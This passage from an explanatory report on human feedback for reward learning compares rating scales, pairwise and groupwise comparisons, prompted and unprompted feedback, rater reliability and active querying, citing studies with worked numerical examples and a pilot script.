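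*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model to account for differences in how people use a rating scale. It sets the boundaries between ratings to match how often the person used each one. If someone called 30 of 100 clips "bad", the boundary goes between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted rewards. A harsh rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries.

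To find out how many steps a rating scale should have, one of the paper's authors rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight steps. Three to seven steps worked better than two or eight, but the test involved only one expert and one task, with three runs per scale. In simulations with artificial raters, longer scales helped on one task and hurt on another.

Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the ratings, without boundaries. Their method takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Clips with the same rating can keep different predicted rewards, whereas the earlier method pulls them towards the same value.

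They tried the method on ratings from eight people, who each rated 100 clips in one or both of two tasks. Participants could choose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Even so, robots trained with the new method learned significantly faster and performed better than those trained with the earlier one. Participants found rating easy, reporting an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Letting people choose their own scale therefore seems workable, provided the learning method can handle different scales.

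This study did not ask people to compare pairs. In simulations on six tasks, the new method matched or beat three comparison-based methods given the same number of answers, but simulated raters' standards don't drift as people's can. Limited testing with people is common in this field. A review cited by Kharyal and colleagues found that fewer than half of the preference-learning methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

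### One output or two

White and colleagues' study of non-experts allowed only two ratings, so it effectively compares verdicts with pairwise comparisons. Twenty people taught simulated robots for 30 minutes with each form, in random order. They gave 14.0 verdicts and 8.7 comparisons a minute, or about 420 and 260 answers per session.

On the two tasks with a measurable score, robots trained on verdicts did about as well as, or better than, those trained on comparisons. Participants found verdicts less demanding but liked the two forms equally. Each task had only six or seven participants, and results varied widely, with one robot trained on verdicts failing badly.

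Ou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. People who chose between two results decided faster per item and needed fewer rounds than people who rated one result with a slider. The study analysed answers from 360 people who were recruited online and passed quality checks, with 30 for each combination of six interfaces and two tasks. The software searched for the settings each person liked best, either four settings of a program that summarised news articles or five colour settings for photos. It showed new results in each round, and after the first few rounds people could stop when satisfied, with a limit of 20 rounds.

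Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. In the robot study, a verdict took 4.3 seconds and a comparison of two clips took 6.9 seconds, or just under 3.5 seconds per clip. So comparisons were faster per item in both studies, even though verdicts were faster per answer in the robot study. Time per answer is the relevant measure for a designer who collects feedback one answer at a time.

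The answer controls probably explain some of the rest. Per round, the slider took about as long as the comparison for text and longer for photos, even though it involved only one result. Positioning a slider is probably harder than pressing one of two buttons. The number of rounds is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used different search software for the slider and the comparison. The results favour comparisons over a single slider, but they aren't evidence against a simple thumbs up or down.

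### Longer lists and groups

The other four interfaces in the study by Ou and colleagues showed several results at once. People rated the results with separate sliders or ranked them without ties, with ties allowed, or with distances. These lists took longer per round than a pair and didn't significantly reduce the number of rounds. The researchers still recommend ranking with distances as the best list format, but they favour the pair when speed matters most. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026, so its search software and summarising model are old.

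Their case for ranking with distances rests mainly on a measure called utility, which is either the rating people gave or the software's estimate of their satisfaction based on their choices. For photos, ranking with distances scored significantly higher than every other format, which supports the recommendation.

The paper makes almost the same claim for text summaries, but its table of results doesn't support it. Ranking with distances did not differ significantly from ranking without ties (p = 0.78), ranking with ties (p = 0.39) or separate sliders (p = 0.17). Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the formats were equally good. The difference from the pair was significant, but it had the opposite sign from the photo result. If the signs mean the same thing in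 both tasks, the pair did better for text.

Utility is also hard to use for comparing formats, because it is calculated from the answers and each format produces different answers. The study measured other properties, such as how closely a summary matched a human-written one and how bright a photo was. Of 50 comparisons between ranking with distances and the other formats, only four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

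Satisfaction also gives no clear reason to choose one form over another. It did not differ significantly between ranking with distances and pairwise comparison in either task, and the paper gives conflicting average scores for the text task. Its prose reports 73.7 for ranking with ties and 63.8 for pairwise comparison, but the estimates in its tables work out at 59.3 and 69.3, respectively.

Ranking with distances may therefore be worth trying for pictures, which people can take in at a glance. For text, each extra item means more reading, and the study gives little reason to show people more than two items at a time.

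Another way to get more from each answer is to compare whole groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips of robot behaviour in a circular chart, with similar clips close together. The user picks two groups, removes or moves any clips that don't fit, and says which group is better. From groups of five and eight clips, the software creates eight training pairs that include every clip at least once. The team also tried using all possible pairs (40 in this example), but the robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

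In an evaluation with experts, the interface collected 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison in the same time. The researchers also used it to teach a double backflip to Hopper, the robot from the backflip experiment. This took 1,032 preferences and 34 minutes, while the single backflip in 2017 took about 900 preferences and just under an hour.

However, a "preference" here means a training pair, and one answer can produce eight. The answer still carries at most one bit of information, plus whatever the person adds by sorting the clips. In the team's simulations, with 400 comparisons each, simulated users who explored the chart trained robots that scored 69% higher on average than robots trained on pairs, but their answers also produced about 690 preferences instead of 400.

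When the team limited both methods to the same number of preferences, the advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.078). Groups chosen by the software, without any exploration, did worse than pairs. The simulated users picked their groups using the true rewards, which a real user can only estimate. Much of the benefit probably depends on the person choosing informative groups, and the evaluation with experts doesn't show whether non-experts could do that after brief instructions.

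### Matching the form to the person

Ghosal and colleagues found that when a system assumes the wrong β, overestimating people's reliability does much more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose a person values one output 1 unit more than another but picks the other by mistake. If the system assumes β = 1, it expects someone with the person's true preferences to give that answer 27% of the time, so one mistake counts only modestly against those preferences. If it assumes β = 5, it expects that answer only 0.7% of the time, so one mistake nearly rules them out. Assuming too low a β mainly makes the system more cautious. If the person never errs, their true preferences remain among the best explanations of their answers whatever β the system assumes.

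Comparisons provided more information than demonstrations of the task when simulated people were unreliable, but less when they were reliable. This held even when β was the same for both forms of feedback. In practice, β may differ between them, because showing a robot what to do is often harder than picking the better of two clips.

The study covered comparisons, demonstrations and commands to stop a robot, but not ratings or rankings. The formula suggests that reliability matters for rankings too. Suppose four summaries have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and someone ranks them by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. With β = 3, they get the whole order right 86% of the time, but with β = 1, only 31%. A partly wrong ranking is still useful, but if β is actually 1, a system that assumes β = 3 will give the ranking too much weight. If long lists tire people, β will also fall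 as the list grows.

A designer can estimate β by asking questions whose right answers are known. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a stated goal, asked for feedback that served it, and chose the β that best explained the answers. They used four goals with five questions each. For summaries, the goal might be "prefer the one that mentions the cost". Running this test for each form of question shows which one people answer most reliably. People may find it easier to follow a stated goal than to consult their own taste, so it is sensible to use a somewhat lower β than the test gives.

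### A decision table

These are starting points for a pilot. The advice on rankings and groups has the weakest support.

| Situation | Form to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The product shows one output at a time | Verdict | Drifting standards; repeat some outputs later to measure them |
| The designer needs to know whether outputs are good enough | Verdict, or a rating with three to seven steps | Most answers falling into one category |
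| Many people give a few answers each | Pairwise comparison, with "equal" and "can't tell" | Winners that are still bad; sometimes ask for a verdict on the winner |
| One person gives dozens of answers | Rating, rescaled for that person | Raw scores, which did no better than verdicts for Yu and colleagues |
| Outputs are long texts | Verdict or pairwise comparison | Reading time, which grows with every item |
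| People can take in several outputs at a glance | Ranking with distances and ties | Slower rounds; check that the extra detail improves the result |
| An expert wants behaviour that is hard to describe | Groupwise comparison | Counting generated pairs as separate judgements |
| Nobody knows how reliable the raters are | Pairwise comparison, piloted with known answers | A system that trusts the answers too much; assume a low β |

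## Making the channel usable with almost no training

Anyone can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button without training, but they need to know what to judge, by what standard, over which stretch of behaviour, and what their answer will change. If the screen leaves any of these out, people make their own assumptions, and the same press can mean different things from different people.

When a robot carries crates past people at workbenches and a pop-up asks them, "How is the robot doing?", some will judge its speed and others how close it came, over anything from the last few seconds to the whole morning. Their answers also depend on what they think the feedback will do. Someone who believes that a thumbs down stops the robot may save it for emergencies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which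 people changed their judgements because they believed the answers would train a system. Some overrode their own opinion to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have.

### One button, four meanings

Suppose the robot turns towards the workbench with a crate and the person presses thumbs up. The press could mean at least four things.

| What the person means | What the software assumes | What the robot learns |
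|---|---|---|
| "Good result": the crate is coming to the right place | The last movement was good | To repeat that movement anywhere |
| "Good step": turning here was sensible | The whole trip was good | To repeat the clumsy parts of the trip too |
| "Keep going": it is about to do the right thing | The movement just finished was good | To turn towards the bench, whether or not it delivers |
| "Better than before" | The behaviour is good enough | To stop improving halfway |

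In a 2006 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, described in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people rewarded an agent in anticipation of good actions instead of for what it had just done. A program that credits each button press to the moments before it, as TAMER does, would then reinforce what the agent did just before the good action. Designers can avoid this by asking for feedback only after an action has finished, or by adding a separate button for encouragement.

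Praise can also depend on how the learner behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe a teaching strategy in which people praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punish it later. For example, someone who wants a robot to stay a metre away might give it a thumbs up when it first moves from 30 cm to 60 cm, then a thumbs down if it is still at 60 cm a week later. Software that averages the two would rate 60 cm as neutral, although the person's wish never changed. However, other research that Loftin and colleagues cite found that people gave much the same feedback whether they thought an agent was learning or giving a fixed performance. A question with a fixed standard, such as "Did it stay at least an arm's length away?", is useful whether or not people judge the robot against its past behaviour.

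When people compare two clips, judging the results and judging the steps can also lead to different choices. In a simplified version of the task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a van starts five moves from its destination. It loses 1 point per move, and gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching the destination. In clip A, the van drives three cells away from the destination and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three cells towards the destination and collects none.

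- **Judged by results, A wins.** It scored −1 and B scored −3. This sum is the partial return, which the reward model in the backflip experiment assumed people compare.
- **Judged by decisions, B wins.** From the start, the van could have finished with 50 − 5 = 45 points. After clip A it is eight moves away and can finish with at most −1 + 42 = 41, so it has wasted 4 points. Clip B has wasted none. This waste is the regret.

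Under the Bradley-Terry rule, someone who judges results picks A 88% of the time, while someone who judges decisions picks B 98% of the time. If people judge decisions but the reward model is trained as if they add up results, it has to fit their preference for B in some other way. It may give coins a negative value, or give points just for being in cells near the destination. In the second case, the van might score more by circling next to the destination than by arriving.

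### What silence means

Someone who presses nothing may approve, disapprove or be distracted. Loftin and colleagues showed that software can still learn from silence if it takes the person's feedback habits into account. Many dog trainers, for example, reward good behaviour and ignore the rest, so their silence signals mild disapproval.

Their model uses three numbers. ε is the chance that the person misjudges an action, μ+ the chance that they stay silent after an action they consider right, and μ− the chance that they stay silent after one they consider wrong. Then

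P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Someone who mostly praises might have ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. They would stay silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was right from 50% to 14%. An explicit thumbs down would lower it to 5%, so silence is nearly as informative. But software that swapped the two μ values, treating this person as someone who mostly criticizes, would raise the chance to 86%. Software that used equal μ values would leave it at 50%.

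Loftin and colleagues studied people's feedback habits by asking them to train a cartoon dog to chase rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen. Volunteers, some from dog-training groups, gave mostly praise in 55% of their 227 sessions, commented on both right and wrong actions in 41%, and gave mainly punishment in only six sessions. Paid crowdworkers gave mostly praise in just 11% of their 519 sessions and commented on both right and wrong actions in 86%. Changing the dog to a robot made no significant difference.

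One program inferred during training what each person's silence usually meant. In situations where explicit feedback had already revealed the right action, it checked whether silence had tended to follow right or wrong choices. It mastered the task in significantly fewer actions than a version that ignored silence, although the two were about equal until the dog was 75% correct. The volunteers were also unusually suited to the method, since about three-quarters of the sessions began with mostly praise.

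A designer who doesn't know people's habits should start by ignoring silence. In another test, the version that ignored silence mastered the task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that averaged presses as numerical scores. It counted only the last press for each action, so people could correct a mistake immediately. They needed to, because 8.5% of the volunteers' presses were wrong. One participant reported mixing up the buttons at first, and another had trouble with the timing.

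### Prompting people or letting them speak up

Prompting people for feedback removes some of the ambiguity about what their silence means, but it may also change their answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates by colour for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot delivered and removed crates and crossed paths with two other robots. A pop-up asked, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" and offered a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Some participants saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the others could open it whenever they liked.

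| | Prompted | On their own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |
| Information per person, at most | 3.4 bits | 4.0 bits |

The last row applies the entropy formula to the other figures. People who answered unprompted gave fewer answers, but these could carry slightly more information because a larger share were thumbs down.

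Their answers also tracked perceived safety, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards, more closely. Each extra unit of perceived safety multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by an estimated factor 2.7 times as large as with prompts, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.7 (a difference of 1.0 on the log-odds scale, interval 0.13 to 1.9). There was no credible difference in workload, although the interval was wide enough to include a moderate one.

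The prompts may have done badly partly because of their design. Software stopped the robot whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always technically "sufficient", even when it felt too close. The prompts also appeared just as the robot finished a job, which may have encouraged a thumbs up. The researchers recruited participants from their own institute and excluded four people who gave no feedback. If those four were in the group that could choose when to answer, as seems likely, the results leave out the main weakness of that approach, which is that some people never answer. No one trained a robot on the answers, so the experiment can't show which set would have produced safer behaviour. Only one of the 20 earlier studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed had measured perceived safety, so there is little to compare these results with.

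A sensible design would keep a button available at all times and add occasional prompts, timed independently of whether the robot has succeeded. The button lets people report an incident while it is fresh, and the prompts gather feedback from people who would never have pressed it. A clear prompt would be "Since the last question, did the robot come closer to you than you wanted?" because it specifies which stretch of behaviour to judge and by what standard.

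### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Designers can also encourage people to interpret a question the way the reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several ways to do this, mostly with the van task. They first taught all participants the scoring rules, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to want.

| Change | People per group | Did choices fit the intended model better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
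|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
| Teach people to work out one of the two | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret; worse for partial return |
| Teach it, then switch to a different game | 10 | For partial return only | Yes, for both |
| Reword the question | 9 | Significantly for partial return only | Yes, for both |

The first method worked, but it requires the reward formula that the system is supposed to learn. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but both rewordings shifted choices only slightly. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for partial return asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the version for regret asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

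Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to random exits, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. The only significant shift was towards judging the decisions instead.

Training seems to have doubled the length of a session from about a quarter of an hour to half an hour, judging by the payments, which the researchers set at $15 an hour based on a pilot. They also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, but a product also receives answers from people who didn't.

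Such changes improve the data when they clarify which of two reasonable questions the person should answer. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and explaining it doesn't change people's goals. But people sometimes have good reasons that the reward model can't represent. Suppose a nurse rejects a reply because it would stop a patient from asking an important question later. If the instructions tell her to consider only the immediate outcome, her answers will fit the model better, but the system won't learn about her concern.

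A better fit doesn't show which of these cases is true, because fit only measures agreement with the model. The fit and the learned reward didn't always improve together. Teaching people partial return improved the fit but made the learned reward worse, which the researchers attribute to a technical limitation of that model. Teaching regret and then switching games improved the learned reward but not the fit. These differences are tentative, because each group had only ten people and the researchers assessed the learned rewards by comparing curves. The researchers also assigned people their goals, so the study doesn't show whether instructions would override people's own goals.

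To check for this, a designer can leave one group without special instructions, train a system on each group's answers, and have the people affected judge both systems' behaviour without knowing which is which. It may also be easier to change the model of how people choose than to change how they choose. After the switch to a new game, regret fitted untrained participants' choices better than partial return fitted trained participants' choices.

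### Showing people what their answers changed

Metz and colleagues point out that good teaching requires the learner to communicate back to the teacher. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) supports this with simulated teachers, who could usually track what a robot had learned if it gave them signals, even when they started with wrong assumptions about it.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested the idea with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected individual moves. The software then selected whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group compared them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies'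 scores differed most. The fourth group only received a notice, and the software adopted every update.

People need this kind of check because feedback doesn't always help. In the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved behaviour on the board the person had corrected, but only 65% improved it across a standard set of 18 boards. When an update made the agent worse, people who saw the most revealing board kept the better policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the corrected board again. The corrected board was better for confirming that a good update had worked locally (89.8% versus 77.7%).

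People also felt that the corrected board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who relied on satisfaction scores might therefore choose the display that hides more of the harm. It makes sense to show both a familiar case and one where the old and new policies differ sharply. Solomon and colleagues used the true scoring formula to find the most revealing board, but designers of a real product would have to look for cases where the two policies act differently. Participants also gave detailed corrections, so the study doesn't show how well this works with a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

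### Signals from the brain and body

For people who can't press a button, researchers have tried to read approval from the brain instead. One approach uses scalp electrodes to detect error-related potentials, brief signals that occur when a person notices a mistake. *Mapping fNIRS Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies trained agents more efficiently with these signals, but that the recordings are short-lived and prone to interference.

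Santaniello and colleagues instead used a headband that measures blood flow at the front of the brain with infrared light. They recorded 25 people who watched or steered a robot arm, a lunar lander and a Flappy Bird agent, then trained classifiers to estimate the agent's performance from the recordings. The table gives averages over six conditions. The F1 score combines the share of cases a classifier detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

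| Classifier | F1, two levels of performance | F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Trained on other recordings of the same people | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Used on a new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Used on a new person after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Without calibration, the classifiers did no better than chance on new people. Calibrating on about 20% of a new person's data still left the two-level classifier wrong nearly half the time, if F1 roughly equals accuracy here. At that error rate, picking one behaviour out of 1,000 would take at least 1,400 readings. The minimum drops to about 130 at the accuracy for familiar people, and to about 17 with a button and the 8.5% error rate from the dog experiment.

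The blood-flow signal also lags by five to seven seconds, so in a fast task the software can't easily tell what the person was reacting to. The team didn't train an agent with the signals. Their classifiers learned to recognise how well the agent performed by a fixed standard, which doesn't always match whether the person liked what it did. Half of the conditions required a keyboard or game controller, so the results may not carry over to people who can't use one.

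An ordinary switch is probably a better first choice for someone who can reliably control any movement, such as a blink or a puff of breath. A switch lets the person answer deliberately and correct mistakes, whereas a brain signal gives them no obvious way to undo a misreading.

### A pilot script

A pilot with ten people who have never seen the system takes an afternoon. For the crate robot, it could go like this:

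1. **Give the instructions on one screen.** "Judge how close the robot came to you since the last question. Press thumbs down if it came closer than you wanted, even if nothing went wrong. Press 'didn't see' if you weren't watching. Your answers will change how much room the robot leaves you from tomorrow. They won't stop it now. To stop it, use the red button."
2. **Show six practice clips with known answers.** For practice only, set an explicit standard, such as an arm's length. Include three good clips and three bad ones, and explain the answer after each.
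3. **Collect 40 judgements.** Show eight clips twice, at least ten clips apart, and hide four more with obvious answers among the rest. Don't explain any answers at this stage.
4. **Ask what people thought they were doing.** "What were you judging?" and "What will your answers change?" are enough. Let them reply in their own words.

The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

| Figure | Sign of confusion | What to change first |
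|---|---|---|
| Last four practice clips | Fewer than eight people get all four right | The instructions; a person who guesses gets all four right 6% of the time |
| Repeated clips | More than 18% of pairs get different answers, which implies over 10% random error | The standard, or the length of the clip |
| Hidden obvious clips | More than one in ten answers is wrong | The button labels, if people say they pressed the wrong one |
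| "Didn't see" | More than one answer in five | The timing of the question, or the view |
| Share of thumbs up | Over 90%, with obvious bad clips among them | The wording; people may be approving by habit |
| First half against second half | Clearly more disagreement or errors in one half | More practice if the first half is worse, fewer questions if the second is |
| Answers in people's own words | Two or more people describe a different task | Whichever of the four facts they got wrong |

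Ten people with eight repeats each give 80 pairs, so if the measured disagreement rate is 18%, the true rate could easily be 10% or 26%. That is precise enough to spot a confusing screen but not to compare two good ones. People who fail the checks should stay in the results, because their failures show what the instructions didn't explain. After each change, the designer needs ten new people, since earlier participants are no longer untrained.

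## Choosing which questions to put to people

After settling the form of the question, designers have to decide which outputs to ask about. Picking outputs at random wastes answers, because the system could often have predicted them. Active querying means choosing each question by how much the system is likely to learn from the answer.

### One round of questioning

The usual procedure goes like this:

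1. List hypotheses about what the person wants and give each one a probability.
2. For every available question, work out how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis.
3. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain.
4. Use the answer to update the probabilities.
5. Repeat until another answer isn't worth the person's time.

The expected information gain is

Gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis)

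The first term is the entropy of the answer given what the system currently knows. The second is the entropy that rater noise would leave even if the system already knew what the person wanted. The difference is how much the answer can reveal about what the person wants.

For example, a writing assistant might write short or long replies, formal or casual, with or without examples, which gives eight hypotheses about which combination a person prefers. We assume that these are equally likely and that the person answers wrongly 10% of the time.

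- **A four-and-four split.** The assistant shows two replies that differ only in length. Each answer has a probability of 50%, so its entropy is 1 bit. Noise accounts for 0.47 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.53.
- **A one-and-seven split.** The assistant asks, "Is short, formal and with examples exactly what you want?" The chance of a yes is 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1, or 20%. That gives an entropy of 0.72 bits and a gain of 0.25.

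The assistant therefore asks about length, and the person picks the short reply. The assistant then multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of that answer if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each of the four "short" hypotheses rises from 12.5% to 0.125 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 22.5%, and each "long" one falls to 2.5%. Asking about length again would now gain only 0.21 bits, while asking about a pair that differs in formality would still gain 0.53.

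If the next two answers favour formal replies and examples, "short, formal, with examples" reaches 73%. The yes-or-no question that did badly at the start is now the best one to ask. It gains 0.43 bits, and a yes raises that hypothesis to 96%.

### Informative questions that nobody can answer

The example assumes the same error rate for every question, but people make more mistakes when two options are close. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to move. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s splits the possibilities exactly in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two clips apart.

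The second term of the formula guards against this. Suppose a clip's value falls by one unit for every metre per second between its speed and the person's favourite, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule. When the clips show 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, people pick the better one at most 55% of the time, so the gain is about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s splits the range at the same point but gains about 0.76 bits.

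Methods that leave out the second term can choose questions that reveal nothing. Under a popular rule called volume removal, the software looks for the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking people to compare two identical clips gets the best possible score under this rule. The rule had worked in practice because the software usually settled on another question before finding that one.

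Fifteen people tried the two approaches on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people tried them on a robot arm. For each task, people answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those answers, so easier questions didn't mean that the system learned less.

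That is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence for active querying in general. In tests with simulated users, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. In the 2017 backflip work, random pairs sometimes did better than actively chosen ones. A pilot should therefore include a group that gets random questions.

The calculation can also allow for an "about equal" button. Bıyık and colleagues assume that people only notice differences above some threshold. With a threshold of 1 unit, someone would press the button 46% of the time when two clips are equally good, but only 10% of the time when they are 3 units apart. Adding the button reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations, but the people in the study didn't have one.

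### When to stop, and when to change the format

Answering each question takes time. If the designer expresses this burden in bits, the software can subtract it from each question's information gain and stop when no question has a positive result. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the best stopping point for their method. In the writing example, the best question after the fourth answer gains 0.09 bits, so an assistant that sets the burden at 0.1 bits per question would stop there. To set the burden, the designer still has to guess how patient people are.

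The format can also change from one question to the next. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) simulated robots that had to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The robots could ask for feedback in several formats, including having a person approve an action, rank two actions, correct a movement or demonstrate a safe one. The software grouped similar situations and asked more often about groups where earlier answers had contradicted its predictions. It then chose a format based on how informative that format had been, how likely the person was to reply and how much effort a reply took, with a bonus for formats it had rarely tried.

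The best feedback format changes as the robot learns to predict people's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approval provides 0.5 bits, takes 5 seconds and gets a reply 90% of the time. It yields 0.09 bits per second of effort. A correction that provides 4 bits, takes 40 seconds and gets a reply half the time yields 0.05, so the approval button is the better choice at first. Once the robot can predict most approvals, each one might provide only 0.2 bits. Its yield then drops to 0.036, and corrections become the better choice.

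The simulated people always answered accurately, and the software was given their willingness to reply in advance, so the study doesn't show how real people would react to a changing interface. When both actions in a ranking question were unsafe, the simulated person picked one at random, and the software recorded that unsafe action as acceptable. Designers could prevent this by adding a "neither" button.

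### How few questions can be enough

Choosing the best next question without planning further ahead can miss a better series of questions. But for a finite set of possible questions, Bıyık and colleagues show that this approach gathers at least 63% as much information as the best series of the same length. With 2.3 times as many questions, it gathers at least 90% as much as that series.

For noisy "good" or "bad" verdicts, Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, derived a bound on the number of questions. Their learner first explores without any feedback, then asks a person about selected actions. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows as

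H × d²

Here H is the number of steps in the task, not entropy, and d measures how complicated the person's judgements are. If the judgements depend on a weighted sum of features, d grows with the number of features, so doubling the features can quadruple the number of questions.

The number of questions needed doesn't depend on how close to perfect the final behaviour has to be, because the learner only has to determine whether the person would call an action good more than half the time. Once its estimate is on the correct side of 50%, making the estimate more precise doesn't change the learner's behaviour.

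This depends on two assumptions. First, the person's chance of being right must exceed 50% by a fixed margin on every action. Someone who is always at least 80% reliable has a margin of 30 points. Borderline actions, which people would call good about half the time, break this assumption. Second, the person's way of judging must be among the possibilities the learner considers. Even when both assumptions hold, the bound shows how the number of questions grows but can't be used to decide how many to budget for, because it leaves out the constants. For a rough idea of scale, Kong and Yang cite earlier experiments in which agents learned complex tasks from 100 to 1,000 answers over about a million steps.

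### Placing a new person among earlier ones

Answers from earlier users can shorten the work for a new one. If people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions, the system can learn those dimensions from many people and then find where the newcomer stands. This is called reward factorisation:

reward for this person = w1 × φ1 + w2 × φ2 + …

Each base function φ scores a reply in one respect and is the same for everyone, while the weights w vary from person to person. Suppose φ1 measures brevity, φ2 measures formality, and someone's weights are 1 and −0.5. A reply that scores 2 for brevity and 1 for formality is worth 1.5 to them, and one that scores 0.5 and −1 is worth 1. By the Bradley-Terry rule, they would choose the first reply 62% of the time.

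*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's preferences as a weighted combination of six to eight base functions. For each question, the software chooses the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the weights that are still plausible. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. A separate model for each user needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

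Most of their results come from users simulated by language models. For 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal", personalised replies beat the original model's replies 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

The paper also reports a test with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering, though it gives their number as 28 in one place and 25 in another. Each made 15 comparisons so the system could learn their weights, then judged 15 more pairs. They preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's default in 67% of cases, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%.

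The result is promising, especially because the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But the personalised replies were rewritten versions of the default, and nobody compared them with replies rewritten to suit someone else. Some of the 67% may therefore reflect a general preference for the rewritten style.

### Starting without earlier users

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called UserAlign that uses no earlier answers. It generates a pool of 20 text replies or 40 images for a single request and looks for the one the person likes best. Each question asks the person to compare the current favourite with the option that could still beat it by the most. To ask fewer questions, the software treats every answer as correct and discards all hypotheses about the person's preferences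 that contradict it.

The researchers recruited 960 crowdworkers. Half played a described character and half followed their own tastes. At the end, they compared the chosen option with the model's default.

| Task and whose taste | Comparisons | Win rate, chosen pairs | Win rate, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions, character's | 5 | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Food suggestions, character's | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% |
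| Food suggestions, own | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food suggestions, own | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, character's | 10 | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Images, character's | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, own | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images, own | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

An option picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so people's answers clearly helped. The benefit of choosing the pairs is less certain because each win rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. For people judging images by their own taste, the difference could easily be due to chance. Role-players had a clear description to follow, which probably made their answers more consistent.

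UserAlign also needs a new set of 10 or 20 comparisons for each request. Few people would make that many each time they wanted a dinner suggestion, so the method suits occasional choices that matter, such as a logo.

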